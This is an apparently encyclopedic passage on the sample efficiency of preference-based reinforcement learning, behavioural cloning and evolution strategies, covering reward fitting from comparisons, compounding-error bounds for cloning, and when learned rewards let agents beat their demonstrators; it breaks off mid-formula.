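# Sample efficiency of preference-based reinforcement learning compared with behavioural cloning and evolution strategies

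## The three methods and the four things they spend

The sample efficiency of a training method is how much performance it gets out of a given amount of data. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives scores and adjusts. In that field, "data" usually means the agent's own trial and error. People can also supply data by showing an agent what to do or judging what it has done. The term is then less precise, because an hour of a person's attention has no fixed equivalent in simulator steps.

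The three methods need very different mixes of resources. Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy recorded examples of the task. Preference-based reinforcement learning asks people which of two pieces of behaviour is better, fits a scoring function to their answers, and trains the agent to score well on it. Evolution strategies add random noise to the agent's parameters and move the parameters towards the noisy versions that scored best. Researchers have used all three on simulated robots or video games, and more recently on large language models.

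### A robot that learns to walk

In Walker2d, a standard task in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a two-legged figure has to move forward without falling over. At each time step, a program reads the positions and velocities of the body (the state, $x$) and sets the torques at the joints (the action, $a$). It chooses actions using a policy, $\pi$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. One attempt produces a trajectory, $(x_1,a_1),\dots,(x_H,a_H)$, and the number of steps $H$ is the horizon. Each step has a numerical reward $r_h$, here mostly forward progress, and the aim is to find a policy with a high expected total reward, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\big]$.

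A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from a person or program that can already do the task. For Walker2d it is usually a program, because few people could control a pair of simulated legs joint by joint. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), for example, used walking demonstrations from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Behavioural cloning

Given $n$ demonstrations, behavioural cloning picks the policy that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. The usual objective is the log-loss:

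$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}-\log \pi\big(a_h^i \mid x_h^i\big)$$

The loss for a step is 0.69 if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no simulator, and the reward does not appear in its loss formula. Foster and colleagues measure success by the gap in reward between the demonstrator and the copy, and they stress that the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad.

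For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Practitioners call behavioural cloning in this setting supervised fine-tuning. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) uses the same sum over the tokens of the assistant's reasoning, responses and actions, and treats the user's messages only as context.

### Preference-based reinforcement learning

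Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Their loop runs like this:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A program cuts out clips one to two seconds long and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie, or skips the pair.
3. Supervised learning fits a reward function $\hat r$ to all the answers so far.
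4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on $\hat r$, and the loop starts again with the new policy's behaviour.

For the walker, the contractors' instructions were to prefer the clip in which the joint connecting its three limbs moves to the right, and to break near-ties by the joint's height. Anyone can apply this rule, even if they couldn't produce the torques needed to move the walker.

Step 3 needs a link between rewards and answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise choices into scores, provides one. It sets the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ at

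$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(x_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(x_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(x_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The fit then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded answers:

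$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big(m\log p+(1-m)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the person prefers the first clip of the pair, and $m$ records the person's answer as 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second, or one half for a tie. People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random.

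Comparisons in this loop are online, meaning that people judge the agent's current behaviour during training. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses an offline version. The program gathers every pair of trajectories and people label the whole batch before anyone fits a reward or trains a policy on it, so labellers never have to wait for a training run.

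Preference-based reinforcement learning for language models usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty uses KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own outputs. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, included a KL term in the objective to keep their summarising model from drifting too far from its starting point, typically their best supervised model.

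### Two ways to maximise a reward

Step 4 of the loop leaves open how to improve the policy. Policy gradients are the common choice, and REINFORCE is the simplest of them:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\Big]$$

The agent samples its actions from the policy, finishes a trajectory $\tau$, and receives the total reward $R(\tau)$. The update then shifts the probability of every action the agent took in proportion to that total. In practice one subtracts a typical total first, so that below-average runs lower the probabilities of their actions. If the walker takes ninety good steps and then trips, a below-average total makes all ninety less likely, and it takes many runs for the updates to favour good steps over bad ones on average.

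Evolution strategies put the randomness somewhere else. In the basic version of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the program makes $n$ copies of the policy, adds Gaussian noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the parameters of each, runs every copy for an episode, and notes its total reward $F_i$. Then

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\big(F_1\epsilon_1+F_2\epsilon_2+\dots+F_n\epsilon_n\big)$$

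where $\alpha$ is the step size. The parameters move towards the noise that came with high scores. The program never has to work out which action was responsible, and it never differentiates through the network. (The two estimates also differ in how noisy they become over long episodes, which is a large part of the theoretical case for evolution strategies.) Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the parameters of language models with billions of them. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained this way with models trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

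Both updates need a number at the end of an episode, and neither formula depends on whether that number comes from a game score, a program that checks answers, or a learned reward. Comparing preference-based reinforcement learning with evolution strategies is therefore slightly mismatched, because learning from preferences is a way to get a reward and evolution strategies are a way to maximise one. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) combined the two by running an evolution strategy against learned reward models on two preference-based assistant tasks, alongside policy-gradient baselines. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept the 2017 preference loop but replaced the policy gradient with DQN, which estimates the value of each action.

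The number of comparisons therefore depends mainly on how the reward is obtained, and the number of interactions mainly on the optimiser. Zhan and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that are linear in known features. The number of comparisons their method needs grows with the complexity of the reward function and does not depend on the environment's dynamics. Once the reward has been learned, any sample-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise it.

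With online comparisons, the optimiser determines which clips people see, and a badly matched optimiser can perform poorly even with a decent reward. On the driving game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 1,600 with 6,800 labels, while the 2017 policy-gradient agent scored 0 with 5,500. On Beamrider, the 2017 agent did better, scoring 10,000 to the other's 3,000.

### Four budgets

Training can use four resources: demonstrations, comparisons, interactions (steps in the environment, or sampled responses for a language model) and computation. Demonstrations and comparisons both take human time, and the amount each takes varies a lot by task.

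In the 2017 experiments, a person took three to five seconds to label each pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing in the same Atari run. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 would take about nine hours. Their agents took 50 million steps, and the labelled clips covered at most 340,000 of them, under 1%. Their demonstrations ranged from 10,475 steps for Breakout to 75,472 for Q*bert, or 12 to 84 minutes of expert play at 15 steps a second.

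Text is slower. For short book passages, Wu and colleagues estimate 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 4 to write a summary, so 6.5 per demonstration. By having labellers make three comparisons per reading, they got the time per comparison down to 1.8 minutes. They also found two training recipes that gave summaries of comparable quality, and multiplying out their timings shows how much the verdict depends on the unit:

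| | Cloning on 10,000 demonstrations | 5,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Human time | about 1,080 hours | about 690 hours |
| Summaries sampled in reinforcement learning | none | up to 200,000 |
| Computation | one supervised training run | two supervised runs (policy and reward model) plus reinforcement learning |

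Preference-based learning and behavioural cloning are tied on labels. Preference-based learning wins by more than a third on hours, while cloning wins easily on interactions and computation. "Sample efficient" could reasonably refer to any of these four measures, so the term is uninformative unless the writer specifies which one.

Optimisers also differ in how much data and computation they need. Salimans and colleagues matched the final performance of A3C, a policy-gradient method, on most Atari games, but used three to ten times as much interaction data. Their method skips backpropagation and the separate network that predicts future reward. This cut the computation by a factor of roughly three, which partly made up for the extra data. Their one-hour runs, spread over many processors, used about as much computation in total as the published one-day A3C runs.

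Some papers measure these resources separately. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports "feedback-efficiency" and "sample-efficiency" as two measures. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) separates computation, the number of queries to people, and regret, which is the total value lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes its method as competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning using "a small number of preference queries". That claim is about questions to people and should not be extended to simulator steps.

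### What a comparison carries, and what a demonstration carries

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if the labeller can also declare a tie. Often it carries less. Wu and colleagues' labellers typically compared all three pairs from a set of three summaries. Three items have only six possible orders, so the three answers together carry at most 2.58 bits. Wu and colleagues estimate that a written demonstration could carry thousands of bits.

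The calculation is cleaner for Atari. The demonstrator chooses one of 18 actions 15 times a second, which gives at most 63 bits a second, or about 225,000 an hour. Comparisons made at 750 an hour provide "only a few hundred bits per hour", according to Ibarz and colleagues. The demonstration figure is a loose upper bound, because holding the joystick left for a second is one decision but is recorded as 15 actions.

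Scores from the environment also carry little information, which helps explain why interactions run into the millions. *SRPO* (2026) points out that a single success-or-failure reward at the end of an episode gives the same number of bits however long the episode was. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) isolates the effect in a task where the learner guesses which digit is in a handwritten image and finds out only whether the guess was correct. Plain policy gradient learns more slowly than supervised training on the true labels, and the paper's improved variant closes roughly half the gap.

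By this count, comparisons provide far less information than demonstrations, but most of the bits in a demonstration describe how one demonstrator happened to move, and these may be of little use for learning what counts as good walking. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of data as choices. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is an implicit choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, so a demonstration usually rules out more candidate rewards. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most useful data to request early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

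That ordering assumes a fairly competent demonstrator. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) multiply the rewards in the choice model by a coefficient $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows the person nearly always chooses the best option. In their simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high $\beta$ but less informative at low $\beta$, even though the simulated person was as unreliable at comparing as at demonstrating.

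## Theory of behavioural cloning and why it rarely beats the demonstrator

Demonstrations of competent walking contain few stumbles, so a policy cloned from them learns how to move while upright but very little about what to do after a foot lands badly. Eventually the policy makes a small mistake and reaches a state unlike any in the demonstrations. It is more likely to err there, and further mistakes take it even further from the demonstrated states. The mismatch between the states in the training data and those the policy encounters when it runs is called covariate shift, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called compounding error.

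Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give two examples from video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They cloned a human driver's steering on a kart track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Extra laps from the human did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone often got stuck against one.

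### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on how much worse the clone can perform than the demonstrator, and this bound grows with the square of the horizon. A simple version of the argument assumes a demonstrator $\pi^*$ that always takes the same action in the same state, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\epsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the demonstrator at step $h$, measured on the states the demonstrator visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_h$ over all steps.

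1. Run the two policies side by side from the same start and with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states.
2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $h$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_h$.
3. After that the training data guarantee nothing, so assume the clone loses all the remaining reward, which is at most $H$.

Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\epsilon_h H\;=\;H^2\epsilon$$

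With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound on lost reward is $100^2\times 0.01=100$, which is all the reward available. This overstates the loss even for a clone that never recovers from an error. If the clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step and earns nothing from its first error onwards, it completes 37% of its runs without error ($0.99^{100}$) and loses about 37 steps of reward on average. If each error loses only that step's reward, the average loss is one step of reward.

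| Steps in the task | Bound, $H^2\epsilon$ | Loss if the first slip is fatal | Loss if each slip costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 901 | 10 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 70 when slips are fatal, and by 10 when they are not.

Ross and colleagues proved a bound for the case where the demonstrator can recover from the clone's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The clone's loss is then at most $uH\epsilon$, which is linear in the horizon as long as $u$ stays small. The proof starts with the demonstrator in control throughout and hands the steps over to the clone one at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ to the loss, and only when the two disagree. The value of $u$ is small for a walker that can regain its balance,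 but may be close to $H$ for one that falls and can't get up.

However, $\epsilon$ in the linear bound is the error rate on the states the *clone* visits. Training on demonstrations alone does not control that error rate. Even when recovery is possible, the clone needs examples to learn how to recover.

### DAgger and the expert's time

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats.

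On the kart track, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. At five labels a second, that is about 50 minutes of corrective steering, which is little time to solve a problem that extra demonstrations had not reduced. Mario took 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds. A planning program with full access to the game's internal state supplied them, and few people would be willing to provide 100,000 labels themselves.

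The number of rounds in DAgger's guarantee also grows roughly in proportion to $uH$, and the expert must be available in every round. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) describes this as often impractical and presents BRIDGE, a method that uses preference comparisons instead.

### Bounds without the horizon

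The quadratic bound was a large part of the case for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap came from the analysis. For a deterministic demonstrator, they proved that cloning with the log-loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose among. The horizon does not appear in the formula, so with a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations reduce the loss to a tenth of $R$ whether the task lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

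This is consistent with the worked example because a 1% error rate fits two very different clones. One makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step run. The other copies 99 of every 100 runs perfectly and gets every step of the remaining run wrong. The first could lose nearly all the reward, while the second loses at most 1% of it on average. Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from the per-step error rate, so it has to allow for the first clone. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of whole runs in which the clone ever disagrees with the demonstrator. That share is the same whether it is measured on the demonstrator's states or the clone's, because the two runs coincide up to the first disagreement. Covariate shift therefore adds no extra factor of $H$.

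The result depends on several assumptions:

- The total reward has a fixed range. If a task pays up to one point per step, then $R=H$ and the loss is linear in the horizon, which is still better than quadratic.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural policies do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, and the quadratic bound returns for tasks that pay at every step.
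- The learner's class of policies contains the demonstrator's policy.
- The demonstrator is deterministic. For one that varies its actions at random, the error generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states and two actions on which every method, interactive or not, falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times $H/n$. So no interactive method can improve on cloning in the worst case when data is measured in labelled trajectories, although DAgger can still do better on particular problems.

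Interactive imitation can also beat cloning when samples are counted by labelled state, as Li and Zhang (2024) do in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Their variant of DAgger asks the expert to label only one state per run. Suppose one interactive label counts as $C$ steps of an ordinary demonstration. Their method then has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, where $\mu$ is again the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If a run is worth 1,000 points and a wrong action loses at most 10, interaction is worth considering when $C$ is well below 100. On several of four simulated-robot tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. The expert was a trained network, so the experiments don't show what $C$ would be for a person.

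### Where the assumptions fail

Most of the theory since 2024 has challenged the assumptions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the learner's policy class contains the demonstrator. This matters when a small model copies a large one, or when the demonstrator can see something the clone can't. The error can then depend on the horizon again. Although the best policy in the class may closely match the demonstrator, log-loss training can pick one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to $H$. The paper proves that no objective that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid this. A different estimator can, but it is computationally impractical.

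The size of the policy class can also grow with the task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studies agents that work at the command line. Training on longer stretches of a demonstration exposes the learner to a richer set of histories, which raises the policy's effective complexity and therefore the number of demonstrations needed. As a result, training on a shorter stretch sometimes has the better guarantee.

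Cloning fails most severely when actions are continuous. A clone that outputs a real-valued torque will almost never match the demonstrator's torque exactly, so every run contains a disagreement, usually at the first step, and the whole-run argument gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems that look easy because disturbances die away by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. Even so, the error of any smooth, deterministic clone in use can exceed its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor exponential in $H$. In the paper's simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning ended up further off course than a controller that did nothing.

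Three changes can limit how errors compound when a clone's actions are continuous. The clone can commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), draw its actions from a more complex distribution, as diffusion models do, or train on demonstrations that spread widely around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and the wider demonstrations. Rounding each continuous action, such as a torque, to a grid makes the actions discrete but adds its own error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the rounding error and the error from limited data add together, and in the worst case both grow with the horizon.

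These results range from no dependence on the horizon to exponential dependence, but someone designing a real system can't use them to predict the loss on a given task. An upper bound covers every task that meets its assumptions, including the worst, while a lower bound shows that at least one bad task exists, often one built for the purpose. Walker2d has continuous torques, which is the setting of the exponential result, yet Foster and colleagues found that their clones lost no more reward at 500 steps than at 50. They had normalised the rewards and given each clone the same network architecture as its demonstrator, so two of the assumptions held by design. The loss did rise with length on a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

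The constants are not much use for forecasting either. A neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, and putting a realistic count into the formula would give an absurd number of demonstrations. But the theory does suggest what to check: how much harm a mistake does, whether the clone can represent the demonstrator, and whether the data include recoveries. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly warns that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success when the policy runs, and advises engineers to look at data coverage and training choices before they blame supervised learning itself. Measuring how far a clone falls short requires running it, as researchers have done with clones of Atari players.

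### What a perfect copy is worth

These bounds limit how far the clone's performance can fall below the demonstrator's. Even with zero loss, the clone would only perform as well as the demonstrator, because the objective rewards matching the demonstrator's choices whether or not they are good.

Suppose a chess player in some position finds the right move 70% of the time and blunders the other 30%. A clone that copies those odds has an average log-loss of 0.61, while one that plays the right move 99% of the time has a log-loss of 1.39, although it is the better player. Training minimises log-loss, so it will push the better clone back towards blundering. A clone can still beat its demonstrator through an imperfect fit, but under Foster and colleagues' assumptions more data removes the advantage, because the clone's runs come to have the same distribution as the demonstrator's and therefore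 earn the same reward.

Pooling data from several demonstrators doesn't by itself let a clone beat the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, a perfect clone of the pool plays the average of their policies. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

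### Cloning only the best runs

Filtered cloning discards the bad demonstrations and clones the rest. Foster and colleagues' theorem covers any demonstrator, so we can treat the kept runs as the work of a new, better demonstrator, provided that a single policy in the learner's class could have produced them. Suppose 1,000 recorded runs average 50 points and the top hundred average 80. Cloning only the top hundred raises the target from 50 to 80, but it uses a tenth of the data, so the bound on the shortfall is ten times as large.

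Cloning only the highest-scoring runs can beat the average demonstrator. If scores depend only on the actions, the target is the average of the kept runs, which can't exceed the best recorded run. If scores also depend on luck, some of the kept runs were merely lucky, and copying their actions won't reproduce that luck. Filtering also requires a way to score runs, so it no longer learns from demonstrations alone. The same scoring method could be used to search for behaviour that nobody recorded.

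### Averaging out mistakes

The better-known exception needs no scores. Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. From a dataset of about a billion games, they trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models no board, rules or rating information. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths.

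The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The gains appeared only at low temperature. Temperature controls how a model chooses among moves. At 1 it samples them according to its predicted probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely one. Suppose every player in the data finds the right move 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread over a dozen other moves at 5% each. At temperature 1 the clone is right 40% of the time, like the players, but near 0 it is almost always right. Low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players, and the result about averages doesn't rule out this gain because the temperature is lowered after training.

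In the 1000-capped model's games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. This is consistent with the vote mostly removing occasional blunders.

A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. In common positions, moves varied less in the games under the 1500 cap than in those under the lower caps, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that the difference between a 1500-rated and a 2000-rated player is more than noise. This is plausible, but it is a guess from three models, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

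Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the condition more directly with 100 simulated experts. Each knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and was wrong about the rest, independently of the others. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote repeats a shared mistake. They also describe a way for a model to outperform its sources without independent errors. People write more about what they know, so on each topic the better-informed sources can outnumber the rest.

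Long tasks make it harder to average out one demonstrator's slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses how well a learner can recover a good demonstrator's policy from noisy demonstrations alone. Even when the noise rate $\eta$ is known, the bound on the learner's error worsens by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ over $H$ steps. At 1% noise, this factor is under 3 for 100 steps and over 20,000 for 1,000. A 1,000-step demonstration with a 1% slip rate almost always contains a slip, and each slip changes the states that follow.

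Even under ideal conditions, a vote can only select a move that the players already make fairly often. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the effect they describe removes errors, and they offer no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert could not have found.

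## Theory of how a learned reward can lead past the demonstrations

A behavioural clone chooses among actions that its demonstrators took. A learned reward scores any behaviour, so maximising it can lead to behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Whether that behaviour is better depends on how accurate the reward is for behaviour unlike the clips that people judged.

### A robot shown running at three speeds

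Suppose a legged robot is recorded running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, in equal amounts, and a person comparing the clips always prefers the faster one. A policy cloned from all the recordings will run at between 1 and 3 m/s, averaging about 2. Cloning only the fastest runs raises the average to 3.

A reward fitted to the comparisons can lead the robot past the recorded speeds. If the reward is proportional to speed, $\hat r = wv$, the person's answers make $w$ positive. At $w=1$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the 3 m/s clip a 73% chance of beating the 2 m/s clip, and the reward gives a 5 m/s run a score of 5, higher than any recording. Reinforcement learning can then find such a run without a demonstration of it. Some of the robot's varied attempts will reach 3.1 m/s by chance, their higher scores make those actions more likely, and the next attempts start from there. This takes many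 interactions but no more human answers.

The comparisons alone don't justify scoring 5 above 3, though. A reward of $-|v-3|$, which peaks at exactly 3, ranks the three clips in the same order, and a robot that maximised it would stay at 3. The extrapolation to 5 depends on the assumption that speed has the same weight everywhere. A neural network also needs some assumption of this kind to extrapolate, but there it is implicit.

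Now suppose the robot falls whenever it exceeds 4 m/s, and a fall is worth nothing. The learned reward wrongly gives its highest scores to speeds above 4 m/s, so optimizing it makes the robot run too fast and fall, which is worse than the slowest demonstration. More comparisons of the original clips would not correct the error, since none of them shows a fall.

One comparison on new behaviour can fix this. The person sees a clip of the robot falling at 5 m/s next to a clip of it running at 3, and picks the run. To use that answer, the reward needs a second feature $f$ that equals 1 when the robot falls, so that $\hat r = wv + uf$. The answer then requires $5w+u<3w$, or $u<-2w$, which puts every fall at up to 5 m/s below an upright run at 3. The best remaining option is to run at 4 m/s, faster than any demonstration. (Real labellers make mistakes, so in practice it would take several such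 comparisons.)

### When a learned reward is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition under which this kind of extrapolation works. They take a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features of the state, $\hat R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is $R^*(s)=\hat R(s)+\epsilon(s)$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ just below 1. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is then certain to earn more true reward than the demonstrations $D$ earn on average if

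$$J(\pi^*)-J(D)\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

- The left-hand side is the room for improvement, meaning the gap in true reward between the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the demonstrations.
- $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the reward error, the largest mistake the learned reward makes in any state. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds it up over the run. The factor of 2 appears because the reward may underrate the best policy and overrate the learned one at the same time.
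- $\epsilon_\Phi$ is roughly the optimisation error. It compares the discounted total of each feature under $\pi^*$ and under $\hat\pi$, and takes the largest difference.

The proof splits the learned policy's shortfall from the optimum into a difference in learned reward and a difference in accumulated reward error. The first is at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ because the weights add up to at most 1, and the second is at most the last term of the condition. If their sum is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the learned policy outperforms the demonstrator.

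For the running robot with $\gamma=0.99$, a constant speed of $v$ earns a return of $100v$. The best upright run earns 400 and the demonstrations average 200, a gap of 200. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.5, the reward-error term is 100, and the guarantee holds as long as $\epsilon_\Phi$ is below 100. If the reward can be off by 1, the term is 200, which equals the whole gap, so the guarantee no longer holds. Before the corrective comparison, the learned reward for a fall was 5 instead of 0, which makes the term 1,000.

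Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat than good ones, and nobody can beat an optimal one. Replacing the average demonstration on the left-hand side with the best one gives a condition for beating every demonstration. For the robot, this reduces the room for improvement from 200 to 100.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It counts the worst reward error in any state, even one that no policy visits. For example, an error in the reward for moving at 5 m/s does no harm if the robot never exceeds 4 m/s. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures distance from the policy that is best under the *true* reward, so if the learned reward is wrong, it can be large even when the search works perfectly. The proof supports a simpler condition. The truly best policy can exceed the policy found, in learned reward, by at most the amount the search falls short of the highest achievable learned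 reward. With a perfect search that amount is zero, so only the reward-error term remains.

### What rankings add to demonstrations

Brown and colleagues also show why comparisons can reduce the reward error. If an expert always picks the best of three actions, a reward that scores the other two equally is consistent with the demonstrations, even if one of them is far worse than the other. A learner using that reward has no basis for choosing between those two if the best action later stops working. From a ranking of all three actions, the learner can infer which of the two is better.

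Each comparison also rules out every weight vector that implies the opposite preference. Brown and colleagues prove that each random, error-free comparison halves the volume of possible weight vectors, so seven are enough to remove 99% of it. Volume is a weak measure when there are many features, however. With 100 features, removing 99% of the volume could mean narrowing the range of each weight by less than 5%. Brown and colleagues also concede that sampling such random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice.

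Two algorithms from this line of work, T-REX and D-REX, beat their demonstrators on many simulated tasks. (Some researchers also argue that a reward can be simpler to learn than the policy that maximises it, a claim that experiments on language models have tested.)

### How the number of comparisons grows

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, count comparisons and environment steps separately, because comparisons usually cost more. Their method works backwards from the last step of the task. In each state it tries pairs of actions, follows each with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and asks a person which of the two continuations is better. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of

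$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons}$$

ignoring logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is four million, or over 5,000 hours at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. The matching lower bound, $SA/\varepsilon^2$, gives 40,000. Both figures are huge for such a small task because the analysis treats every state separately, so an answer about one state says nothing about its neighbours.

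Features let answers carry over between states. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. In each round the agent runs two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, and a person compares the resulting trajectories. With $s$ for a policy's expected score, the regret after $T$ rounds is

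$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(s(\pi^*)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(\pi_t^1)+s(\pi_t^2)\big)\Big)$$

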